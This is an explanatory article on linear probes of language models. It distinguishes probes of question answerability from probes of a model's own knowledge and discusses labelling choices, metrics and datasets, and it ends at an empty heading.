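# Answerability and model knowledge as separate targets for probes of language models

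## What a probe is, and two questions it can be asked

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers have built probes for parts of speech, the truth of statements and deception. Other probes predict whether a question has an answer, or whether a particular model can supply it. A probe can detect one of these two properties without detecting the other.

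Asked for the birth year of Charles Darwin, Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, correctly answers 1809. Asked for the birth year of Yokozuna, an American wrestler, it answers 1972, but the right answer is 1966. Both exchanges come from *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), which tested this and other models on about 16,000 such questions about notable people. The model's error about Yokozuna could be corrected by looking up his birth year. If the model were asked in what year a human will first walk on Mars, a kind of question the dataset does not contain, it might also name a year, but no reference work could confirm or correct its answer.

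Suppose a researcher labels every question "succeeds" or "fails" and trains a probe on those labels. The Yokozuna and Mars questions get the same label, so training doesn't teach the probe to tell them apart. If the probe then gives a new question a low score, the researcher learns that the question resembles the failures, but not which kind of failure it resembles.

### Activations, layers and positions

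A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vectors that come out of a layer are its activations, which many papers call "hidden states". We write $h^{(l)}$ for the activation after layer $l$ and $d$ for its length, typically a thousand to several thousand numbers. A model with 32 layers that reads a 20-token question produces 640 of these vectors, so the researcher has to choose which ones to probe.

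Most studies probe the last token of the prompt. A token's vector can only draw on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the first whose vector can reflect the whole question. Probing there also gives a prediction before the model has written a word. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, runs the model once over each prompt without generating any text and stores the last token's vector at every layer.

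A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it reads. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained a separate probe at each layer of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to detect whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Through layer 4 the probes did little better than chance; they improved through the middle of the network and levelled off by layer 16. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern for a probe of the model's own correctness. Trying every layer and reporting only the best result overstates the probe's accuracy, because some layer will score high by luck. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore set aside 10,000 trivia questions solely for choosing the layer.

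### Two linear probes

The first standard probe is logistic regression. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) writes it in the usual way:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h^{(l)} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of $d$ weights, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make $\hat{y}$ match the labels as closely as possible. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, the probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training set, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

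The second probe needs hardly any fitting. Average the activations of all the questions the model got right, average those of all the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far along the line from "wrong" to "right" an activation lies. In two dimensions, let the averages be $(4, 3)$ for right and $(1, -1)$ for wrong. Then $w = (3, 4)$, its length is 5, and the midpoint is $(2.5, 1)$. A new question with activation $(3, 2)$ scores $(0.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/5 = 1.1$, on the "right" side, though short of the 2.5 that the average right answer would get. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 examples with this method.

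Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, compared logistic regression with the difference of means on questions that came with a passage of text. On the dataset used for training, logistic regression caught slightly more of the unanswerable questions (87% against 83.6% for one of their two models). On other datasets, the share it caught fell by about 30% on average, compared with about 7% for the difference of means. The comparison is not quite even, because they computed many difference-of-means directions and kept the one that most changed the model's behaviour, but made no such selection for logistic regression.

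### What an AUROC says

Researchers mostly report a probe's quality as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3 to three questions that a model answers correctly, and 0.5 and −1.2 to two that it answers wrongly. Of the six possible pairs of one correctly and one wrongly answered question, the correctly answered question scores higher in five (the exception is −0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

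AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so nobody has to pick a cut-off. Its value depends heavily on which examples count as negative. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 when separating Darwin-like questions from Mars-like ones may do little better than chance when separating them from Yokozuna-like ones.

### The two targets

A probe's target is the property a researcher wants it to detect. The first target here is answerability, which is whether a question's answer is available from a stated source, such as a supplied passage or the whole human record. The second is knowability, which is whether a particular model can supply the correct answer under a stated prompt and sampling method. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it can supply it under those conditions.

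Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on a smaller model to predict where a much larger model would be more confident about the next token. They use "knowable" to mean roughly what a better model would know, which is somewhere between answerability and model knowledge.

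Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows that answerability and model knowledge differ as targets within the same models. He put between 240 and 300 questions to each of five models and sorted them into correctly answered, wrongly answered though answerable, and unanswerable. He then scored each question by the model's confidence in its answer, computed from its output probabilities, and by the output of a logistic-regression probe trained to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. For the smallest model, in standardised units, confidence averaged 0.77 for the correct group, −0.23 for the wrong group and −0.05 for the unanswerable group. The probe averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same groups, so it scored the wrongly answered questions close to the correctly answered ones, while confidence scored them close to the unanswerable ones.

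Wagner retrained the probe without any wrongly answered questions, because the original labels put right and wrong answers in the same class and could have made the probe group them together. The retrained probe still placed wrongly answered questions with correctly answered ones. It separated them from unanswerable questions at an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but from correctly answered ones at only 0.60 to 0.70. The models answered just 28 to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so the correct group was small. A more serious problem is that a classifier given only the words of the questions separated answerable from unanswerable questions at 0.87, so much of the probe's success on this dataset could come from vocabulary.

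Crossing the two targets gives four cells, and whether all four can hold anything depends on the source of the answer.

| Source holds the answer | Model can supply it | Source: the human record | Source: a supplied passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Darwin's birth year | The passage states the fact and the model finds it |
| Yes | No | Yokozuna's birth year | The passage holds the pieces but the model fails to combine them |
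| No | Yes | Empty | The passage omits the fact and the model remembers it |
| No | No | The year of the first Mars walk | The passage omits the fact and the model never learned it |

The third row is necessarily empty in the column for the human record, because a model can supply a correct answer only if there is one. A model might guess the right year for Mars by luck, but nobody could check the guess at the time. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) builds the same entailment into its definitions. It treats what a model holds in its parameters as a subset of what humans know, and separates "model-specific unknown" knowledge, which people have and the model lacks, from "model-agnostic unknown" knowledge, which nobody has.

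Let $K$ be 1 when the model knows the answer to a question and $A$ be 1 when the question has one. The cell with $K = 1$ and $A = 0$ is empty, so the covariance of $K$ and $A$ is $P(K)\,(1 - P(A))$, which is positive whenever the model knows some answers and some questions are unanswerable. A perfect detector of either target will then beat chance on the other, by a margin that depends on the mix of questions, so beating chance is weak evidence about which target a probe detects.

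When a passage is supplied, a question can be unanswerable from it even if the model knows the answer. In an example from Lavi and colleagues' data, the question is when the NBA, the American basketball league, added the three-point line, and the passage is about an indoor soccer league that also used one. The correct label is "unanswerable", yet the date will have appeared in many models' training data. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) reports that models without instruction tuning often gave the correct answer when no supplied document contained it, despite instructions not to answer in that case.

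This cell can be large: *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the supplied text was insufficient. By the paper's account, memory probably explains most of these answers, but some were lucky guesses, which have even odds on a yes/no question or on which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the model combined the text with what it already knew, and neither would have been enough alone. Another model labelled whether the text was sufficient, and it agreed with human judgement on 93% of a 115-item test, so a few of these cases are labelling errors.

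### Decodable and used

A high AUROC shows that a property is decodable, meaning that the activations carry enough information for the probe to recover it. It does not show that the model uses that information when it generates text. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task, and nothing in that second step tests what the model does with the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an activation can also carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

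Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing its activations and seeing whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a probe that detects whether statements are true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many separate features, and ranked the features by how heavily the probe weights them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False output is to them. Removing features high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This is a small preprint about one model, and the gap depends partly on the ranking method. When the ranking also accounted for how active each feature was, removing the chosen features flipped 17.6%. Still, the probe's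 weights alone were a poor guide to what the model used. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in vision models that count objects, where swapping some activations changed the answer although probes recovered little from them.

A model may also use information that doesn't show in its answers. The model that Villuri and colleagues studied answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic items, half of which were invalid, while a probe separated valid from invalid items at 0.96. The gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the items at 0.89. Most of the information had therefore reached the output scores, but it was lost in the answers because the threshold between "yes" and "no" was badly placed.

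At least one study has directly tested whether a model uses an answerability direction. Lavi and colleagues added their unanswerability direction to the activations while the model ran, and the model declined to answer about 97% of the unanswerable questions. When they subtracted the direction instead, it declined about 19%. So the direction does influence whether the model declines. It is less clear whether the direction represents answerability itself, because adding it also made the model decline 95% of the answerable questions, and they had chosen it for its ability to make the model produce the word "unanswerable".

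A probe that reliably flags bad questions is useful whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. Whether the model uses it matters a great deal, though, for any claim that the model "recognises" its own ignorance.

### Target and label

A probe is trained on labels, the values that somebody recorded for each example, rather than on the target itself. It learns whatever in the activations best separates one label from the other. Belinkov makes the general point that a dataset represents its task imperfectly.

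Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues labelled each response by whether it matched a reference answer. They counted "I don't know" as incorrect, so their label puts an honest refusal in the same class as a confident error. Those refusals lay at the far "wrong" end of their direction, beyond the ordinary mistakes, and they suggest that it could be a direction for confidence. The labels in Wagner's main dataset have a different limit. As he states, they record whether a determinate answer exists, but not whether any given model can give it.

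Two researchers could train probes on these two kinds of label and both describe the result as detecting what the model doesn't know. If both probes work correctly, the model-knowledge probe should score the question about Yokozuna with the questions the model gets wrong, while the answerability probe should score it with the questions that have answers.

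## Stating the target: answerable from what, known by which model

Whether the question about Yokozuna's birth year is answerable depends on which sources are allowed. Reference works give the year, but the question itself doesn't, and a passage about sumo probably wouldn't either. Whether Mistral 7B knows the year depends on how researchers ask, how many times they ask, and which answers they accept as correct. Researchers who make these choices differently can give the same question opposite labels, so they need to write down their choices before collecting labels.

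### Five kinds of question without an answer

The questions in this table all lack an answer, but each lacks it relative to a different source.

| Question | Source | Why the source has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does yellow bile cause warm diseases? | Any source | The question assumes something false |
| How many pebbles lie on a particular roof? | The human record | Nobody is likely to have counted |
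| What are the stars made of, asked in the early nineteenth century? | The human record at that date | Nobody had found out yet |
| How many more points does a class need, if one pupil's score is missing? | The question itself | The question omits a quantity |
| Who was first inducted into a hall of fame, given an article that names no members? | The supplied passage | The passage omits the fact |

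The yellow bile question comes from Wilholt's *On Knowing What One Does Not Know* (2020), which builds on the work of the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. Wilholt calls a question "sound" if it has a correct answer, and this one isn't sound. Under Belnap and Steel's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. The yellow bile question presupposes that yellow bile causes warm diseases. It doesn't, so no source could hold a true answer.

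A reader with a medical textbook could still reply that yellow bile causes no such thing. Philosophers call this a corrective answer, and most of them, including Belnap and Steel, don't count it as a direct answer. A researcher has to decide whether to count it as an answer when labeling questions. If it counts, the question is answerable and a model that offers the correction knows the answer. Otherwise, a model that offers the correction is declining to answer.

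People can also be wrong about which questions are sound. Wilholt's example is Newton, who thought the question of how light waves propagate had no correct answer. A "false presupposition" label therefore depends on what annotators believe at the time.

Wilholt doesn't know how many pebbles are on the main building of Bielefeld University and expects that nobody ever will. He doesn't know the distance from Calgary to Miami either, but he assumes that other people do. Both questions are sound, but only the second has an answer in the human record. They therefore get the same label if a researcher labels questions by whether a true answer exists, but different labels if the criterion is whether anybody has recorded the answer.

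If a question is merely open, its answerability label needs a date, because someone may answer it later. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn the chemistry of the stars, but scientists later did. Raleigh's *What can we know about unanswerable questions?* collects several such cases. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford publicly dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. After reading about it in the next day's newspaper, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

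Raleigh discusses C. S. Peirce and Nicholas Rescher's thesis that nobody can know that a particular open scientific question will stay open forever. Rescher argues that future science will use concepts nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can now tell what it will be able to answer. Raleigh thinks this gives at least some good reason to accept the thesis. If the thesis is correct, an annotator can justify the label "nobody had answered this by 2026" but not the label "unanswerable". The date when the model's training data ends also matters. A question that scientists settled after that date is answerable from today's record, although every text the model learned from treated it as open.

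A question that omits a quantity is different again, because reference works don't help. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, print a school problem about four pupils collecting points. Adam has 50, Betty has 30% more than Adam, Tom has 30 fewer than Betty, and Marta has three times as many as Tom. The class needs 400 points. Together they have 255, so they are 145 short. Suppose we delete Adam's score and call it $A$. The total is then

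$$A + 1.3A + (1.3A - 30) + 3(1.3A - 30) = 7.5A - 120$$

and the class is $520 - 7.5A$ points short, which is a different number for every value of $A$. Adam exists only in the problem, so the only place to look for his score is the question itself.

It can be hard to say which quantities a question needs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* describes a set of conversations in which a user reveals the conditions of a task one message at a time. A conversation keeps the label "underspecified" until the user has given every condition on a required list. Eight people audited the conversations and found that the lists often included conditions that only confirmed what a reader would assume anyway, so some conversations were labeled "underspecified" when a sensible reader could already have answered. The researchers then used another model to shorten the lists.

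Kadavath and colleagues quote a Wikipedia article about an Idaho hall of fame for rodeo riders. The article gives the hall's founding date, names its founders and mentions a yearly induction ceremony, but names no inductees. It therefore can't answer who was inducted first, though someone at the hall presumably could. It does answer "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", but only for a reader who already knows that Idaho is a state, which the article doesn't say. Anyone labelling questions by whether a passage answers them has to decide how much background knowledge to assume.

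These distinctions also matter for probes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* found that probes transferred well between datasets whose questions lacked an answer for the same reason, but unevenly when the reasons differed.

### Knowledge as a probability

Model knowledge comes in degrees. The same model may answer a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, so it is natural to define the target as a probability. Let $M$ be the model, $q$ the question, and $c$ everything else in the prompt. Let $D$ be the decoding method, which is the rule for choosing each token from the model's output probabilities, and let $g$ be a grader that compares the response $y$ with a reference answer $a$. Then

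$$p(q) = \Pr\left[\, g(y, a) = 1 \mid M, c, D \,\right]$$

where $M$ generates $y$ from $c$ and $q$ using $D$. A researcher can change this probability by changing the prompt, the decoding method or the grader, without touching the model.

Nobody can observe $p(q)$ directly, so researchers estimate it by asking the question many times. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, needed such an estimate to study how training a model on new facts damages its recall of old ones. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each of which began with four example questions and answers of the same type. For each prompt they took one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They took another 16 by sampling at random from the 40 most probable tokens at temperature 0.5, a setting that favours likely tokens but allows some variety. This gave two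 estimates:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{\text{correct greedy answers}}{10}, \qquad \hat{p}_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{\text{correct sampled answers}}{10 \times 16}$$

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, where they use the two estimates to sort facts into four categories. A fact is "HighlyKnown" if all ten greedy answers are correct and "MaybeKnown" if only some are. It is "WeaklyKnown" if no greedy answer is correct but at least one sampled answer is, and "Unknown" if none of the answers is correct. For example, the fact that Scott McGrew is a journalist was WeaklyKnown to their model, because its greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the sampled answers.

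How much a model knows then depends on the threshold for counting a fact as known. Dimakopoulos and colleagues sorted 81,700 questions this way for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. About 23% were HighlyKnown, while the model answered about 62% correctly at least once. A paper could report either figure as the share of facts that Gemma knows.

The grader can matter just as much for a single question. Gekhman and colleagues give the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" as an example of an Unknown fact. The reference answer is Hubbard County, and the model's attempts included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Several American places share the name Benedict, so the question omits something a person would need to answer it, and the Unknown label reflects that flaw rather than what the model knows. The right Benedict is in Minnesota, but a model that answered "Minnesota" would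 have failed too, because the grader accepted only exact matches. Gekhman and colleagues checked that exact matching agrees closely with a softer measure based on shared words. That supports exact matching on average, but the softer measure would also reject "Minnesota", which has no word in common with "Hubbard County".

### Six correct answers out of sixteen

Most probes need a yes-or-no label, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 6 of 16 samples from one prompt, a rate of 0.375. Published rules differ on how to label that question.

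| Rule | Where it appears | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Known if any answer is correct | Gekhman and colleagues | Known |
| Known if more than 25% are correct | Kadavath and colleagues, for some tests on hard maths problems | Known |
| Known if more than 50% are correct | Kadavath and colleagues, for most tests | Not known |

A fourth option is to leave the question out. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, so it would normally drop this one. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes classification easier, because the probe is never trained or tested on the questions in between. Its AUROC will probably be higher as a result.

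Sixteen samples are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. With 6 correct out of 16, a 95% confidence interval for $p(q)$ runs from about 0.18 to 0.61, which includes both of Kadavath and colleagues' thresholds. If the true rate is 0.375, a new set of 16 samples will contain more than eight correct answers about one time in ten, and the question will count as known under the 50% rule.

The "any correct answer" rule has a different weakness, because the label depends on the number of samples. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 15%, with 16 samples and $1 - 0.99^{160}$, or 80%, with 160. Gekhman and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. That seems reasonable for a question with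 many possible answers, such as Scott McGrew's job, but much less convincing for a yes-or-no question, where a model that guesses will soon be right.

Lucky guesses can even pass a 50% threshold. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three-quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks a number from it at random appears to know the answer with probability 0.75.

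Even an accurate estimate of $p(q)$ measures only whether the model succeeds, not whether it represents its own ignorance. Wilholt draws the same distinction for people. On Wilholt's account, conscious ignorance also requires believing that one doesn't know the answer and that there is an answer to know. Columbus didn't know the distance from the Canary Islands to Japan, which was almost five times what he believed, but he wasn't consciously ignorant of it because he thought he knew. A probe that predicts wrong answers would flag Columbus's estimate, but that wouldn't be evidence that he doubted it.

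### When the prompt supplies the answer

Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier, attached to a language model, to predict the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when sampled at temperature 1. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". The training questions had no accompanying article. For the question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the classifier for a 52-billion-parameter model predicted 18%. When the researchers put the Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall before the question, the prediction rose to 78%.

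These are predictions for one question, and the model's actual success rate may have been different. Across questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions that come with relevant Wikipedia articles, adding the article also raised the average prediction. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

A second experiment suggests that the classifier does not simply give a higher score to any question with helpful-looking text attached. Kadavath and colleagues added hints to maths problems and found that P(IK) rose as they revealed more of a correct hint. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the classifier but still produced lower scores than good hints. Hints taken from a different problem lowered the score.

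Adding the article changed only $c$, not the rodeo question or the model's weights, so "the model knows this" is incomplete unless we also say what the prompt contained. A researcher studying what the model remembers should specify in the target that the prompt supplies no relevant text. If the aim is to predict whether the model will answer a user correctly, the target should include the supplied text, because the model will have it when answering.

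The experiment can't show which of the two targets a probe detects, because adding the article changed both. It raised the model's chance of answering correctly and also made the question answerable from the prompt. The output of a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained the answer would have moved in the same direction. A question about Darwin's birth year would be a better test. Adding his biography makes the question answerable from the prompt, but it hardly changes the chance of a correct answer if the model can already recall the date.

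### Taxonomies of knowledge boundaries

Two taxonomies from 2024 include the wording of the question in their definition of what a model knows. Both represent a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs that ask for the same thing in different ways, and compare the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with a threshold.

*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) sets the threshold somewhere above 0.5 and sorts knowledge into three categories: "prompt-agnostic" if the model passes with every wording, "unanswerable" if it fails with every wording, and "prompt-sensitive" otherwise. "Unanswerable" describes one model's failure, so if Mistral 7B failed every wording of the question about Yokozuna, his birth year would be "unanswerable" for Mistral, even though anyone can look it up. The taxonomy has no separate category for things that nobody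 knows.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of unknown knowledge. "Model-agnostic unknown" knowledge has no question-and-answer pairs to test, while "model-specific unknown" knowledge has such pairs but the model fails on all of them.

| Result | *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary* | *Knowledge Boundary* survey | Gekhman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
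| Correct with every prompt tested | Prompt-agnostic | Prompt-agnostic known | HighlyKnown |
| Correct with some prompts | Prompt-sensitive | Prompt-sensitive known | MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown |
| Never correct, though people know the answer | Unanswerable | Model-specific unknown | Unknown |
| Nobody knows the answer | No separate category | Model-agnostic unknown | Outside the scheme, since every question has a reference answer |

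The columns match only loosely, because Gekhman and colleagues keep the question fixed and vary the examples that precede it, while the other two vary the wording of the question.

An average over prompts can hide the difference between the first two rows. Suppose we sample 16 answers to each of ten prompts and the model gets 60 of the 160 right, an average of 0.375. It might get 6 of 16 right with every prompt, which suggests that it knows the fact only weakly. Or it might get all 16 right with three prompts, 12 with a fourth and none with the other six, which suggests that it knows the fact but most of the prompts fail to elicit it.

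The third row is hard to establish. One wording of a question that reliably gets the right answer is enough to show that a model knows a fact, but no finite number of failures can show that every possible wording would fail. Gekhman and colleagues therefore describe their Unknown facts as "most likely" unknown to the model.

The formulas also have a problem in the fourth row. If a question has no known answer, there are no pairs to test, so "the model passes on every pair" and "the model fails on every pair" are both trivially true. The survey avoids part of this problem by adding, in words, that model-specific unknown knowledge must have at least one pair. A researcher can avoid all of it by determining whether the question has an answer before asking whether the model knows it.

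"Model-agnostic unknown" is also a broader category than its definition suggests. The survey discusses ambiguous and controversial questions under this heading, but not all of them are cases of missing human knowledge. "Where is Benedict located?" is ambiguous, but its answer is well known once somebody names the state. A model might also find an answer that humans don't yet know. If it proved an open conjecture and mathematicians checked the proof, humans would then know the answer and the label would have to change.

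### A template

For answerability, a researcher can state the target by completing this sentence:

> The probe should detect whether [source, as of a given date], together with [background knowledge the reader may use], provides [a direct answer, or either a direct answer or a correction] to the question.

For the rodeo questions, the target might be stated as "The probe should detect whether the passage in the prompt, together with common knowledge such as the names of US states, directly answers the question." The passage is fixed, so it needs no date.

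For model knowledge, the sentence needs more blanks:

> For questions that have an answer in [source], the probe should detect whether [grader] accepts more than [threshold] of [model]'s attempts, given [prompt and any supplied text] and using [decoding method and number of samples].

With the sampling method from *MoRFI* and a threshold of one half, the target would read: "Among questions that have an answer in Wikidata, the probe should detect whether Gemma 2 9B, given no supplied text, produces an answer that exactly matches Wikidata's in more than half of 160 attempts. The attempts are 16 samples from each of ten prompts, with four examples per prompt, drawn at temperature 0.5 from the top 40 tokens."

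## Labels that record whether a passage contains the answer

Researchers don't need to run a language model to label whether a passage answers a question. Reading-comprehension datasets contain many questions paired with passages that answer them, but passages that look as though they should contain the answer and don't are harder to find. Most of the research uses three datasets, and the answer is left out in a different way in each.

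### Three ways to leave out an answer

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created SQuAD 2.0 by paying crowdworkers to write questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one worker asked for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The paragraph mentions the treaty but doesn't name it, and a careless reader might pick the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which appears just after it. The dataset combines 53,775 of these questions with answerable ones from an earlier version.

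Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the "unanswerable" questions and found that the paragraph did answer 7 of them. In 21, the worker had swapped a name, number or date. Another 24 asked for something the paragraph didn't cover. One of these asked who discovered the bacterium *Y. pestis*, and its paragraph said that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. Encyclopedias name Alexandre Yersin as the discoverer, but the paragraph doesn't mention him, so the question is labeled "unanswerable".

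Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia article. Annotators marked the paragraph that answered the query, if there was one. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) sampled 100 of the queries without an answer and found that 20 weren't questions, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". Others are ordinary factual questions whose answers are on the web but not in the article that the search retrieved, according to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020).

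Probe researchers mostly use a version of Natural Questions from *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The answerable examples pair each query with the paragraph that annotators marked as containing the answer. The unanswerable examples use the unmarked paragraph from the same article that is closest in meaning to the query. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the unmarked paragraph lacks the answer.

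The query alone may also reveal the label. The test set has 7,719 unanswerable examples and 3,489 answerable ones. If each query appears at most once in each class, more than 4,200 of the unanswerable examples use a query with no answerable counterpart. Some of those queries are probably fragments like the Mariah Carey one, which a probe could learn to classify as unanswerable without using the passage.

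In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using the same question in both classes. They joined simple questions into longer ones, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Answering it requires knowing that Sam Nujoma was the first president and that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. To make an unanswerable version, they picked one of the component questions and assembled a set of paragraphs that never mentions its answer. One of the researchers judged 50 random examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45. Slobodkin and colleagues also rebuilt this dataset, replacing each missing paragraph with the most similar one that didn't answer the component question.

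In all three datasets, the label depends only on the passage and the question, so it can't record what any model can answer from memory. Trivedi and colleagues tried to keep memory out of MuSiQue. They dropped candidates if language models of the time could answer the first component question without a passage. That limited what those models could answer from memory, but a later model may well be able to name Nujoma's successor unaided, and the label will still be "unanswerable" when the passage omits the name.

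### Probes on models that answer anyway

Slobodkin and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's activations distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions even when the model answers both. They tested three models trained to follow instructions: Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, with 11, 20 and 30 billion parameters. For each model and dataset they trained a separate probe, as follows:

1. Sample 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples from the training set, plus 200 more for tuning.
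2. Give the model each passage and question with an instruction to answer.
3. Record the final-layer activation for the first token that the model generates.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from this activation.

They reported F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, here multiplied by 100. These are the results for Flan-UL2:

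| What does the flagging | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's replies, plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| The model's replies, prompt with an option to decline | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Probe, prompt with an option to decline | 89.9 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| Probe on the embedding layer, plain prompt | 39.4 | 42.2 | 15.1 |
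| A rule that flags every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, Flan-UL2 answered most of the unanswerable questions. Adding a sentence on how to decline greatly improved its replies but hardly changed the probe's score. The same was true of the other two models, except that OPT-IML's probe score on MuSiQue rose from 75.5 to 84.9. So the activations carried most of the information about answerability even when the prompt didn't mention declining and the model invented an answer.

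Slobodkin and colleagues use a probe on the embedding layer as their baseline. In that layer, a token's vector doesn't yet depend on the surrounding text, so it can't reflect whether the passage answers the question. Beating this baseline shows that the final-layer probe uses something the model computed from the context, but that could be a shallow cue, such as how many words the passage and question share. A classifier trained on the words of both would be a harder baseline to beat.

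The last row of the table follows from the number of examples in each class and isn't from the paper. On Natural Questions, 69% of the test examples are unanswerable, so a rule that flags everything as unanswerable has an F1 of 81.6, not far below the probe's 87.3. The probe is probably much better than this gap suggests, because it was trained on equal numbers of each class, so its training didn't reward flagging everything. F1 is a poor measure of the difference on such an unbalanced test set. The results on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are more convincing.

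Slobodkin and colleagues also looked at candidate answers that the models generated but didn't output. Beam search, a common way of generating text, keeps several candidate answers and outputs the most probable one. As they increased the number of candidates from one to seven, replies such as "unanswerable" appeared among them more often, although the top answer hardly changed. This result fits the probe results and doesn't depend on a trained classifier.

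Each probe's F1 fell on the other two datasets but stayed well above the embedding-layer baseline. That baseline is low, so this alone is modest evidence of a shared signal. *Knowing When Not to Answer* provides stronger evidence. Its 2026 replication on six newer models found AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90 for transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, and AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of classes.

### Erasing the direction

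Slobodkin and colleagues then tested whether Flan-UL2 uses the information that the probe detects. They used LEACE, which computes the smallest change to a set of activations that prevents any linear probe from recovering the label. They applied this change to the final layer while the model generated the first token of its answer to each SQuAD 2.0 question.

After the erasure, the model was worse at declining to answer, and its F1 on unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions that it answered with exactly the right words also fell, from 87.1% to 82%. The larger effect on declining suggests that the erased information matters particularly for that behaviour. Erasing a random direction as well would show how much of each drop comes simply from disturbing the final layer.

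This result comes from one model on one dataset. It is also hard to interpret because the erased direction is in the final layer, which the model uses directly to compute its output scores. The direction may therefore have more to do with producing a word like "unanswerable" than with comparing the passage and the question.

### Choosing a direction by its effect

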